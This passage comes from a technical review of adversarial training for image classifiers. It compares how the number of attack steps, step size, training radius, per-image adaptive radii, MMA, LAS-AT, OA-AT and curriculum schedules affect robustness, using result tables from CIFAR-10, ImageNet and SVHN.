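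The two sweeps gave different results for short attacks. Gowal and colleagues' one-step and two-step networks kept 33% and 48% accuracy, while Qin and colleagues' kept none. Checkpoint selection may explain part of the difference, since keeping the most robust checkpoint can preserve a good network from a run that collapses later. Step size may explain more. Qin and colleagues used a step of 0.1 for their main CIFAR-10 networks, large enough to move a pixel value across the whole box in one step. If they also used it in the sweep, their one-step attack always ended in a corner of the box.

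Large steps would also explain why Qin and colleagues gained only 0.23 points by going from four steps to sixteen, while Gowal and colleagues gained 3.4. If an attack can cross the box in one step, extra steps don't let it reach any further. This explanation is a guess, because the two groups' training settings also differed in other ways.

$\gamma$ and robustness change together, but one may not cause the other. Qin and colleagues therefore trained networks on clean images with $\gamma$ as an added penalty, which they estimated with a short search. On a slightly narrower network, the penalty with two search steps gave 44.50% accuracy under the strong attack, while ordinary adversarial training with two steps gave 0%. Since both used the same number of steps, the straighter loss surface probably explains the difference. With a single step, the penalty gave only 1.60%, so this method also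 fails when the search is too weak.

### ImageNet, and the effect of clean images

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, ran a similar sweep on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained ResNet-152s with a radius of 16/255. Both the inner attack and the test attack pushed each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class. The test attack was PGD-2000 with steps of 1/255.

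They trained some networks only on attacked images and others on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The figures are accuracies under PGD-2000, in per cent:

| Steps in training | Attacked images only | Clean and attacked | Clean and attacked, separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.9 | 0.0 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 36.8 | 3.2 | 32.8 |
| 20 | 38.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| 30 | 39.2 | 20.9 | 38.3 |

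When Xie and Yuille trained only on attacked images, cutting the attack from 30 steps to five lowered accuracy under attack by 3.3 points. The attacks with five, ten and twenty steps all covered the same total distance, 20/255, because those with fewer steps used larger ones. Dividing that distance into twenty steps instead of five raised accuracy under attack by 2.3 points, so finer steps help even when the total distance stays the same. Accuracy on clean images fell from 67.0% with five steps to 62.3% with thirty.

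The number of steps mattered far more when the training data included clean images. Testing the ten-step networks with only PGD-10 would have favored the less robust one. The network trained with clean images scored 56.6% under PGD-10, compared with 53.6% for the one trained without them, but under PGD-2000 it scored 3.2% and the other scored 36.8%.

Xie and Yuille blame batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales its inputs using their mean and variance over the current batch of images. After training, the layer uses stored averages of these statistics. Clean and attacked images produce quite different means and variances inside the network, so averages over a mixture of the two don't suit either kind. To test this, Xie and Yuille gave each kind of image its own normalisation layers and shared all other weights. With 30 steps, accuracy rose from 20.9% to 38.3%. Accuracy was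 39.0% when they replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes its statistics from each image separately.

Normalisation explains most of the damage, but not all. Even with separate normalisation layers, cutting the attack from 30 steps to five led to a drop of 7.1 points, about twice the drop when training without clean images. Xie and Yuille also note that mixing clean and attacked images did not cause this harm at a radius of 8/255 or on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. They suspect that the two kinds of image differ less in those cases.

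Changing the number of steps also resolved a dispute over adversarial logit pairing, a method that trains the network to give similar logits to a clean image and its attacked version. An earlier evaluation had found that the method gave almost no robustness. Xie and Yuille got 2.1% accuracy under PGD-2000 with settings close to the original ones, including a ten-step attack during training. They then changed the settings one by one, and most of the changes hardly mattered. But increasing the number of steps from ten to thirty and using a somewhat deeper network raised accuracy from 3.3% to 23.0%.

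All these ImageNet figures come from a lenient test, because making a model predict one random class out of 1,000 is harder than causing any error. Qin and colleagues ran an untargeted attack, which counts any error as a success, on a published ResNet-152 that had also been trained with 30 attack steps at this radius. The model's accuracy under that attack was 6.3%.

### Choosing the step size

If $K\alpha$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, an attack that starts from the clean image can't reach the edge of the box, so the network in effect trains at the smaller radius $K\alpha$. A random start reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

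Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran into this problem when testing finished classifiers. One was a small network that detects malicious internet traffic from 43 numerical features. They attacked it with ten PGD steps at radii up to 0.30 and averaged its accuracy over the radii. FGSM brought the average down to 0.713. PGD, which should be stronger, did worse with small steps:

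| PGD step size | Total distance | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

The attack's short reach at large radii explains the results better than clipping at small radii, which is how Rajhans and Khawarev explain the weakness. Clipping does occur at the smallest radius, 0.033, where the attack reaches the edge in four steps. But they also write that ten steps of 0.01 cover the largest radius, 0.30, when those steps cover only 0.10. Ten steps first reach 0.30 at a step size of 0.03, and PGD overtook FGSM at a step size somewhere between 0.02 and 0.05.

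Very large steps have the opposite fault, which the two-step attack in the worked example illustrates: it jumps back and forth across the peak. An algorithm could avoid both faults by choosing each step from the loss it finds. Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, tried this with backtracking line search, a standard technique in optimisation. With $p$ as the gradient at the current image $x'$, the search begins with a large $\alpha$ and halves it until

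$$L(x'+\alpha p)\ \ge\ L(x')+c\,\alpha\,p^{\top}p,\qquad c=10^{-4}.$$

The gradient predicts that a short step will raise the loss by $\alpha\,p^{\top}p$. The search accepts any step that achieves at least one ten-thousandth of that rise, so it mainly rejects steps that overshoot and lower the loss.

On MNIST, Xiong and Hsieh trained a small network with ten-step PGD and reached 87.33% accuracy under PGD. With line search in the training attack, they reached 88.71%. The advantage remained when they also used line search in the test attack, with accuracies of 86.09% and 88.00% respectively. However, the baseline was low, since ordinary PGD training reached 94.89% under PGD-10 in the paper's main MNIST experiment. The 1.4-point gain under PGD may not carry over to a stronger baseline.

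Line search also takes a lot of computation, because each trial step needs another forward pass. Xiong and Hsieh considered it impractical for training and replaced it with a learned optimizer, a tiny recurrent neural network that chooses the steps. The network applies the same 120 weights to each pixel value separately. At every step, it combines the gradient for that value with a memory of earlier gradients and outputs how far to move. While the classifier learns to lower the loss on the attacked images, the optimizer learns to raise it, with the loss at later steps counting more.

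The benefit on CIFAR-10 was modest. The figures are each network's lowest accuracy under any of five attacks, and each entry comes from the worst of five training runs:

| Network and method | Ordinary PGD (%) | Learned optimizer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, adversarial training | 40.75 | 42.89 |
| VGG-16, TRADES | 45.95 | 47.23 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 45.13 | 45.98 |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES | 52.68 | 54.11 |

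The learned optimizer roughly doubled the training time. About twenty ordinary PGD steps would take the same time, and Xiong and Hsieh's baseline used ten. Since Gowal and colleagues gained half a point by going from ten steps to sixteen, extra steps alone might have produced some of the improvement. The five attacks used for evaluation included PGD-100 and a 100-step Carlini and Wagner attack, but not AutoAttack. Neither line search nor learned optimizers have replaced the fixed step size in ordinary practice.

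### Training with two steps or one

The strongest evidence for very short attacks on ImageNet comes from Qin and colleagues' linearity penalty. At a radius of 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained with the penalty and a two-step search kept 47.00% accuracy under a 200-step attack with 20 restarts, compared with 39.70% for ordinary adversarial training with 30 steps. On 128 of Google's specialised chips, the two-step training took 7 hours and the 30-step training took 36. The gap of more than seven points is too large to be explained by the small test set of 1,000 images.

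At 16/255 the advantage disappeared. The penalty then needed ten steps and gave 6.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 6.3% for ordinary training, and clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

One-step training can also lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks partway through training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports this in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy on validation images attacked with PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, but it still resisted FGSM.

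Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two successive checkpoints, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The similarity between the directions of the training attack and a PGD-10 attack fell from 0.82 to zero, where 1 means identical. The training attack had stopped finding harmful directions, so the network was in effect training on clean images. Accuracy under PGD-3 rose to 86%, so PGD-3 did not reveal the problem either.

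Pan also measured training loss and PGD-10 accuracy along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy fell by about three quarters. Because the loss is nearly the same in both states, minimizing it does not push the weights back toward the robust one. As a remedy, Pan checks PGD-10 accuracy after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy has dropped more than eight points below its best value.

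The comparison with multi-step training comes from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which Pan wrote with Xin Yao. It covers 21 training methods, all with a radius of 8/255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent, for some of them and for Pan's later method:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD | 44.33 | 21.44 | 17.04 |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 |
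| FGSM | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 |
| FGSM from uniform noise | 43.09 | 21.42 | 16.33 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 |
| NuAT | 50.10 | 14.41 | 10.20 |
| LIET | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45 | 27.15 | 20.47 |

The best one-step methods now match multi-step training on these small images and take less time to train. A CIFAR-10 run of Pan's method takes 1.05 hours, compared with about two for multi-step PGD. The multi-step network with averaged weights is the fairer comparison, because the benchmark also keeps a running average of the weights for the one-step methods. Compared with that network, Pan's method scores the same on CIFAR-10, 0.25 points higher on CIFAR-100, and 0.70 points higher on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs.

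These methods change more than the number of steps. Pan's method adds two penalties on the difference between the logits for the clean and the attacked image. These penalties discourage abrupt changes, much as Qin and colleagues' linearity penalty does. The method also needs different penalty weights for each dataset. NuAT, the source of one of the penalties, does well on CIFAR-10 but badly on the other two datasets. Plain FGSM is at least seven points behind multi-step PGD on CIFAR-10, even though the benchmark keeps each run's best checkpoint.

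Researchers have also applied one-step training to larger images. *SORA* (2026) reports 57.26% clean accuracy and 18.56% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at a radius of 8/255. Both figures are higher than N-FGSM's.

Reliability is harder to establish than average accuracy. Two of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none of four collapsed with them. Pan calculates that zero collapses in four runs is still compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

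## Attacking some examples harder than others: the choice of training radius

The designer of a network that must withstand changes of up to 8/255 can train it at a slightly larger radius to leave a safety margin. The designer can also give each image its own radius, because some images lie much closer than others to the boundary between two classes.

### One radius for every image

Gowal and colleagues tried the simplest change, enlarging the radius for every image. They trained WRN-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 at radii 10% and 20% above the usual one. They tested every network at 8/255 with the same attacks as in their experiment on the number of steps. The last row gives TRADES at the usual radius for comparison.

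| Training | Clean (%) | Under attack (%) | Clean, extra images (%) | Under attack, extra images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| PGD, 8.8/255 | 82.13 | 51.65 | 90.16 | 58.72 |
| PGD, 9.6/255 | 83.60 | 51.81 | 89.39 | 58.77 |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 82.74 | 51.91 | 88.36 | 59.45 |

Without extra images, increasing the radius by 20% raised accuracy under attack by 1.01 points, more than four times the spread of 0.23 between identical runs. Most of that gain came from the first 10%. The gain is about twice what the same group got from raising the number of steps from ten to sixteen, and a larger radius takes no extra computation. Any loss in clean accuracy is hard to measure here, because identical runs have a spread of 1.2 points and the network trained with the largest radius had higher clean accuracy than the one trained with the middle radius.

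The trade-off looks worse with the extra images. Accuracy under attack rose by only 0.36 points, not much more than the 0.25-point spread between identical runs, while clean accuracy fell by 1.54 points.

With the larger radius, plain PGD training matched TRADES when CIFAR-10 was the only training data, but not when the extra images were added. Gowal and colleagues also enlarged the radius for TRADES but saw no similar improvement. They suspect that a larger radius helps TRADES less because TRADES already balances clean and robust accuracy.

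Increasing the training radius much further does real damage. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at twice the usual radius and tested them at both radii. They used AutoAttack, Square and GAMA, a strong gradient-based attack. In the table, AWP stands for adversarial weight perturbation, which also perturbs the network's weights before each update.

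| Method | Training radius | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, 8/255 (%) | GAMA, 16/255 (%) | Square, 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 15.77 | 26.47 |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 | 32.25 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.42 | 19.27 | 27.82 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.12 | 10.10 | 18.87 |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47 | 49.87 | 19.66 | 28.51 |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63 | 40.55 | 15.92 | 24.16 |

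As one would expect, PGD training at 16/255 raised robustness at the large radius by 11 points and lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. TRADES and AWP got worse on every measure, including robustness at the training radius.

Addepalli and colleagues blame a conflict in the training objective. At 16/255 an attack can make a frog look partly like a deer, but the image is still labeled "frog" in training. This explains the lost clean accuracy well, but not why TRADES lost robustness at 16/255 when PGD gained it.

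### Raising and lowering each image's radius

If the conflict arises only for some images, it makes sense to shrink the radius for those and leave it unchanged for the others. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argued that even 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images and needlessly small for others. Their example is a picture of a bird that an attack can turn into something like a deer without leaving the box. A network that labels everything in that box a bird will misclassify real deer that look similar.

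Nobody knows the right radius for each image in advance, so the method finds it by trial. Suppose image $i$ has radius $\varepsilon_i$ from the previous epoch. The algorithm first attacks the image at the slightly larger radius $\varepsilon_i+\gamma$, and if that succeeds, it attacks again at $\varepsilon_i$. The outcomes give a proposed radius:

$$\varepsilon_i'=\begin{cases}\varepsilon_i+\gamma & \text{if the attack at } \varepsilon_i+\gamma \text{ fails,}\\ \varepsilon_i & \text{if it succeeds but the attack at } \varepsilon_i \text{ fails,}\\ \varepsilon_i-\gamma & \text{if both succeed.}\end{cases}$$

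The new radius is a weighted average of the old and proposed radii, $(1-\beta)\varepsilon_i+\beta\varepsilon_i'$. On CIFAR-10, Balaji and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1.9 (in units of 1/255) and $\beta$ to 0.1, so a radius moves by at most 0.19 per epoch. An image that starts at 8 would need about 42 epochs of successful attacks to reach zero.

Training begins with five or ten epochs at a fixed radius of 8/255, because an untrained network misclassifies nearly everything, which would shrink all the radii. If the network misclassifies a clean image, it trains on that image instead of the attacked one. The trial attacks require a lot of computation, since each image needs one or two of them before the attack that produces the training image.

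The average radius settled near 11/255, well above the usual 8/255, though the radii for some images stayed below 8/255. Images with small radii tended to be ones that people also find ambiguous. The table compares the results with ordinary training at a fixed 8/255, under a PGD-1000 attack at 8/255 with two restarts.

| Dataset and network | Clean, fixed (%) | Clean, adaptive (%) | PGD-1000, fixed (%) | PGD-1000, adaptive (%) |
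|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20 | 87.26 | 42.36 | 41.16 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | 86.85 | 91.34 | 44.84 | 46.54 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11 | 63.90 | 19.91 | 17.11 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-32-10 | 59.58 | 68.80 | 25.49 | 24.36 |

(For the wide network on CIFAR-10, two other tables in the same paper give the clean accuracy as 90.67%, with identical figures under attack.)

These gains in clean accuracy are large, but training at a smaller fixed radius also raises clean accuracy and reduces robustness. Balaji and colleagues therefore compared the adaptive networks with a series of networks trained at fixed radii from 1/255 to 8/255. For a given clean accuracy, the adaptive networks were more robust than the fixed-radius ones.

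However, the fixed-radius networks were weak. The ResNet-18 kept 42.36% accuracy under PGD-1000, while Pang and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 kept 52.45% under an attack of the same length. Weight decay probably explains part of the gap, since Balaji's group used 0.0002 for this network and Pang and colleagues found that robustness is very sensitive to it. On CIFAR-10, adaptive radii gained at most 1.7 points under attack, far less than the ten-point gap between these two networks trained without them. It is unclear whether adaptive radii would still help a better-trained network.

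On ImageNet the method mostly moved robustness from large radii to small ones. The figures are for a ResNet-152 under PGD-1000, which pushed each image towards a random wrong class:

| Training | Clean (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) | 12/255 (%) | 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 16/255 | 57.26 | 56.77 | 54.75 | 49.86 | 40.40 |
| Adaptive | 67.44 | 65.97 | 59.28 | 45.01 | 27.85 |

The only adversarially trained baseline on ImageNet used a radius of 16/255. The adaptive network is better than this baseline up to 8/255 and worse from 12/255 on, but a network trained at a fixed 8/255 might show the same pattern. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from individual radii and how much from smaller ones.

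Balaji and colleagues published before AutoAttack existed, so they tested with PGD and with attacks transferred from separately trained copies of the networks. Going from PGD-10 to PGD-1000 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by two points or less for both kinds of training, so the adaptive networks' measured robustness doesn't seem to depend on the attack being short. But all these PGD runs maximize the cross-entropy loss, and Pang and colleagues' ordinary PGD-trained network lost almost four more points when AutoAttack replaced PGD-1000. The adaptive network's lead on the wide architecture is only 1.7 points, which is smaller than that drop, so it needs to be tested with AutoAttack before anyone relies on it.

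### Training on the nearest mistake

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, replaced trial and error with an explicit objective. MMA stands for max-margin adversarial. The margin here is a distance in the space of images: the length of the smallest change that makes the network wrong. If $z_j$ is the logit for class $j$, then

$$d_\theta(x,y)=\min\|\delta\|\quad\text{such that}\quad \max_{j\neq y}z_j(x+\delta)\ \ge\ z_y(x+\delta).$$

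An input is robust at radius $\varepsilon$ exactly when its margin exceeds $\varepsilon$, so the natural aim is to enlarge the margins. In the notation of Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i\in S^+}\max\{0,\ d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\}\ +\ \beta\sum_{j\in S^-}L(f_\theta(x_j),y_j).$$

$S^+$ contains the images that the network classifies correctly, and $S^-$ contains those it misclassifies. A misclassified image has no margin to enlarge, so the network trains on its clean version. An image's margin term is zero once its margin exceeds the cap $d_{\max}$, which keeps training focused on images closer to the boundary.

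The difficulty is that $d_\theta$ is the outcome of a search, and it isn't obvious how to differentiate it. Let $\delta^*$ be the smallest change that reaches the boundary, and let $\ell$ be the margin loss, meaning the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. On the boundary $\ell=0$. Suppose a small change in the weights lowers $\ell$ at $x+\delta^*$ by an amount $\Delta$. That point now lies inside the correct region, and the attack has to travel further to make the network wrong. If the loss there rises at a rate $r$ per unit of distance, the extra distance is about $\Delta/r$. Therefore

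$$\nabla_\theta d_\theta(x,y)=-\frac{1}{r}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x+\delta^*,y).$$

Because $r$ is positive, lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point always enlarges the margin. This is the ordinary adversarial training update, applied at a different point. The proof assumes a smooth loss and a single nearest boundary point, which are similar to the assumptions behind Danskin's theorem.

In practice, MMA training drops the factor $1/r$ and replaces $\ell$ with cross-entropy. This replacement has some justification, because cross-entropy equals $\log(1+e^{s})$, where $s=\log\sum_{j\ne y}e^{z_j}-z_y$ is a smoothed version of the margin loss. The gradient of cross-entropy therefore always points in the same direction as the gradient of $s$. MMA training also adds an ordinary loss on clean images.

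To find the boundary point, the algorithm first runs PGD at a trial radius taken from the image's last known margin, which gives it a direction to search. If the attack succeeds, a binary search along the line between the clean image and the attacked one locates the boundary. If the attack fails, the search continues outwards along the same line. The result can only overestimate the true margin, since another direction might reach the boundary sooner.

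Ding and colleagues also apply this analysis to training at a fixed radius. They show that when the radius is smaller than an image's margin, the training step raises a lower bound on the margin. When the radius is larger, the step raises only an upper bound, so the margin itself may not change.

### Three inputs, three rules

The two-pixel classifier from the first section shows how these rules differ. Its score is $2x_1-x_2$, positive for the first class, and the margin of a correctly classified input is that score divided by 3. The example uses three inputs of the first class and compares training with a fixed radius of 0.10, with instance adaptive radii, and with MMA and a cap of 0.12. For the adaptive rule, the radii start at 0.10 and move in steps of 0.02 without averaging, while the weights stay fixed until the radii settle.

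| Input | Score | Margin | Score after an attack at 0.10 | Adaptive radius | Point that MMA trains on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.40, 0.71) | 0.09 | 0.03 | −0.21 | 0.02 | (0.37, 0.74) |
| B: (0.40, 0.59) | 0.21 | 0.07 | −0.09 | 0.06 | (0.33, 0.66) |
| C: (0.40, 0.23) | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.18 | none: margin above the cap |

With a fixed radius, the attack moves A well into the other class's region, where A contributes the highest loss. If A is an ambiguous picture of a frog, the attack turns it into a deer, but it is still labeled a frog in training.

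The adaptive rule reduces A's training radius until the attack on A just fails. It raises C's radius to 0.18, even though nobody may ever test at that radius. MMA trains A and B on the boundary, where both points score zero, and its margin term excludes C. So the adaptive rule largely leaves A's margin small, while MMA keeps training to enlarge it until it reaches the cap.

### How MMA training performed

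Ding and colleagues trained WRN-28-4 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them at eight radii from 4/255 to 32/255, using repeated PGD runs and attacks transferred from other networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent at some of these radii and the average over all eight.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 12.33 | 1.56 | 20.03 |
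| PGD at 16/255 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 22.73 | 7.01 | 23.21 |
| PGD at 24/255 | 10.90 | 10.60 | 10.34 | 10.00 | 9.69 | 9.83 |
| MMA, cap 12/255 | 88.59 | 67.96 | 43.42 | 11.45 | 1.43 | 19.15 |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 18.91 | 4.77 | 22.51 |

PGD training at 24/255 failed, leaving the network's accuracy at about chance. MMA training worked with an even larger cap because the cap only limits the attack size. Early in training the margins are small, so the attacks are small too. The cap therefore needs much less careful tuning than a fixed radius.

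The network trained with a cap of 32/255 has similar accuracy to the one trained with PGD at 8/255 on clean images and at the usual test radius, and is clearly more accurate at 16/255. Training with PGD at 16/255 gives even higher accuracy at that radius, but clean accuracy is more than 15 points lower.

The advantage at 8/255 is only 0.71 points, and a stronger test makes it doubtful. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the network with the cap of 32/255, its accuracy fell from the published 47.18% to 41.44%. This 5.74-point drop is about two points larger than the one Pang and colleagues saw when they moved from long PGD runs to AutoAttack on a PGD-trained network. If Ding's PGD baseline had lost four points under AutoAttack, it would have been more accurate than the MMA network. The case for MMA therefore depends on its behaviour across many radii.

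That may be the right goal when nobody knows the test radius. Hardy and colleagues make this argument for decisions such as lending, where the input is a table of facts about an applicant. A small change in those facts might be an attempt to fool the model or a real improvement that ought to change the decision. Training at a large fixed radius makes it harder for rejected applicants to reverse the outcome. There is also no obvious default radius like 8/255. They report that adaptive radii made models more robust with little effect on what applicants must change.

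### Letting a second network choose the attack

A learned model could also choose all the attack settings. *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a second network, a ResNet-18, to choose a radius between 3/255 and 15/255, a step size between 1/255 and 6/255, and a number of steps between 3 and 15 for each training image. PGD then attacks the image with those settings, and the classifier trains on the result.

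The second network, called the strategy network, learns by trial as well. If $\theta$ is the classifier's current weights and $\theta'$ its weights after one update on the attacked image, the reward for a choice of settings is

$$R=L_{\text{attacked}}(\theta)-2\,L_{\text{PGD-10}}(\theta')-4\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta').$$

The first term favours attacks that raise the current classifier's loss. The other two favour attacks that leave the classifier with a low loss after one update, both under a standard PGD-10 attack at 8/255 and on the clean image. Without them, little in the objective would steer the strategy network away from the strongest attack available.

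Jia and colleagues train the strategy network with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, because gradients can't flow back through a discrete choice such as "seven steps". REINFORCE samples a choice from the network's probabilities, then shifts those probabilities in proportion to the reward. Training a ResNet-18 this way took 365 minutes, compared with 261 for ordinary PGD training.

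The CIFAR-10 results for WRN-34-10 include AutoAttack, and the gains survive it:

| Method | Clean (%) | PGD-50 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.17 | 54.88 | 51.69 |
| PGD with learned settings | 86.23 | 56.12 | 53.58 |
| TRADES | 85.72 | 55.90 | 53.40 |
| TRADES with learned settings | 85.24 | 56.80 | 54.15 |
| AWP | 85.57 | 57.92 | 53.90 |
| AWP with learned settings | 87.74 | 59.79 | 55.52 |

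For plain PGD training, the gain was larger under AutoAttack (1.89 points) than under PGD-50 (1.24), the opposite of what gradient masking would produce. Accuracy under AutoAttack also rose by 1.17 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.96 on Tiny-ImageNet.

It is less clear that the gain comes from tailoring the attack to each image. The strategy network starts by choosing radii from the whole range and ends up choosing mostly a few large ones, so its effect is partly that of two simpler methods, using a radius above 8/255 and increasing the radius during training. Gowal and colleagues gained 1.01 points with a fixed radius of 9.6/255, just over half of what the learned settings achieved, without extra computation. Jia and colleagues showed that random search and two automatic tuning methods over the same ranges did worse, but training with a larger fixed radius would have been a more informative comparison.

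One of their comparisons overstates the benefit of learned settings. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 55.61% with learned settings, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network. But the group's own PGD baseline, which uses fixed settings and keeps the best checkpoint instead of the last, already reaches 55.08%, so nearly all of the roughly ten-point gain comes from better training in general. On the much larger WRN-70-16, AWP with learned settings reached 57.61% under AutoAttack, compared with 57.20% for Gowal and colleagues' best network without extra data, though these networks also differ in other ways.

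Later work has done little to settle the matter. In June 2026, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* cited LAS-AT as a method that adjusts the attack for each image, but did not test it. The 2026 paper's baselines for the same architecture score 48.18% (plain PGD) and 49.33% (TRADES) under AutoAttack, both more than three points below the corresponding baselines in LAS-AT. This gap between two groups running nominally the same method is larger than the gain from LAS-AT's learned settings, so only a comparison within one codebase could show whether those settings still help.

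### When the attack changes what a person sees

All these methods assume that the original label stays correct, but at larger radii it sometimes doesn't. Addepalli and colleagues divide the images in the box into those that a person would still give the original label and those they would label differently. A good classifier should keep the original label for the first group and agree with the person on the second. On CIFAR-10, they regard changes of 8/255 as imperceptible and say that changes of 32/255 often alter the label. They chose 16/255 because both kinds of image occur at that radius.

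Even at a radius of 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that one altered image in ten no longer fits its label. Their network was very robust, and attacks on robust networks tend to produce changes that look like another class, whereas attacks on ordinary networks produce changes that look like noise.

Asking people to label attacked images during training would be too slow, so the group's method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT), constructs the two kinds of image directly. The attack radius grows during training. Up to 12/255, the method assumes that no attack changes the correct label. Beyond that, it alternates between two kinds of update.

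In one update, the attack maximises cross-entropy minus a penalty on LPIPS, which uses a network's internal features to measure how different two images look. The penalty steers the attack towards changes that a person would overlook, and the classifier is trained to give the attacked image the same prediction as the clean one. LPIPS usually uses an ordinary AlexNet, an early image classifier, but an adversarially trained network was needed to distinguish these changes from ones a person would notice.

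In the other update, the attack is ordinary PGD, which on a robust network tends to change what the image shows. Here the classifier no longer has to reproduce its clean prediction. Its target is

$$\alpha f_\theta(x)+(1-\alpha)f_\theta(x+\hat\delta),$$

where $\hat\delta$ is an attack at a radius at least as large as the final training radius. Suppose the network gives the clean image 90% frog and 5% deer, and the strongly attacked image 30% frog and 60% deer. With $\alpha=0.5$, the target for the moderately attacked image is 60% frog and 32.5% deer. The network may admit that the frog has begun to look like a deer, which removes much of the conflict that ruined training at 16/255. The target does depend on the network's own judgement of the strongly attacked image, so it is only as good as that judgement.

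Addepalli and colleagues report that OA-AT outperforms PGD training, TRADES and AWP on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, and also at the usual 8/255.

If a gradient-based attack at 16/255 turns the frog into a deer and the classifier answers "deer", the test counts an error although the classifier is right. The group therefore measures robustness at this radius mainly with attacks that use no gradients, such as Square, because their changes rarely alter what a person sees. But these attacks are also weaker. At 16/255, the PGD network trained at 8/255 is 26.47% accurate under Square and 15.77% under GAMA. Nobody has worked out how much of that gap comes from images whose label really changed and how much from mistakes that Square missed.

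## Starting with weak attacks and strengthening them during training

Addepalli and colleagues raised the radius during training, and the strategy network of Jia and colleagues produced larger radii by the end of training than at the start. In both methods this increase was one change among several. Other groups have made it the main idea, training on weak attacks first and strong ones later, as in curriculum learning, where a model sees easy examples before hard ones. They have gradually increased the number of steps, the closeness of the attack to a maximum, and the radius.

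### More steps, lesson by lesson

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) argued in *Curriculum Adversarial Training* that a network trained against strong PGD from the first update overfits to that attack. Their method divides training into lessons. Lesson 0 uses clean images, and lesson $l$ uses PGD with $l$ steps, up to seven on CIFAR-10. Each attack starts from the clean image and takes steps of size $\varepsilon/l$, so its steps add up to $\varepsilon$ and it never leaves the box. A pixel value reaches the edge of the box only if its gradient has the same sign at every step.

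After each epoch, the trainer runs every attack from lesson 0 to the current lesson on a validation set and counts the images that the model classifies correctly under all of them. When this count has not risen for ten epochs, the trainer restores the best weights so far and starts the next lesson.

This basic version made the networks less robust than ordinary PGD training did, and Cai and colleagues traced this to two causes. They called the first forgetting. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, a ResNet-50 reached almost 100% accuracy under six-step and seven-step attacks after lesson 7. By lesson 9, its accuracy under the six-step attack had fallen below 10%. To counter forgetting, they used batch mixing, which fills each batch with equal shares of clean images and images from each attack used so far.

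The score of almost 100% is suspicious, because a ResNet-50 with ordinary training classifies only 95.66% of clean SVHN test images correctly. Label leaking would explain both this score and the later fall, since the pattern an attack leaves in the image depends on how many steps the attack takes.

The second cause was that networks trained on attacks of up to seven steps failed against longer ones. Raising the maximum wouldn't solve this, since an attacker can always take more steps. Cai and colleagues therefore added quantization, which rounds every pixel value in a test image to 4 bits (16 levels) before the network classifies it. The levels are about 16/255 apart, so a change of up to 8/255 can only leave a pixel value at its level or move it to a neighbouring one. They reasoned that with so few options, a weak attack would mostly find the same images as a strong one, although even two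 options per pixel value allow about $2^{3072}$ versions of a CIFAR-10 image.

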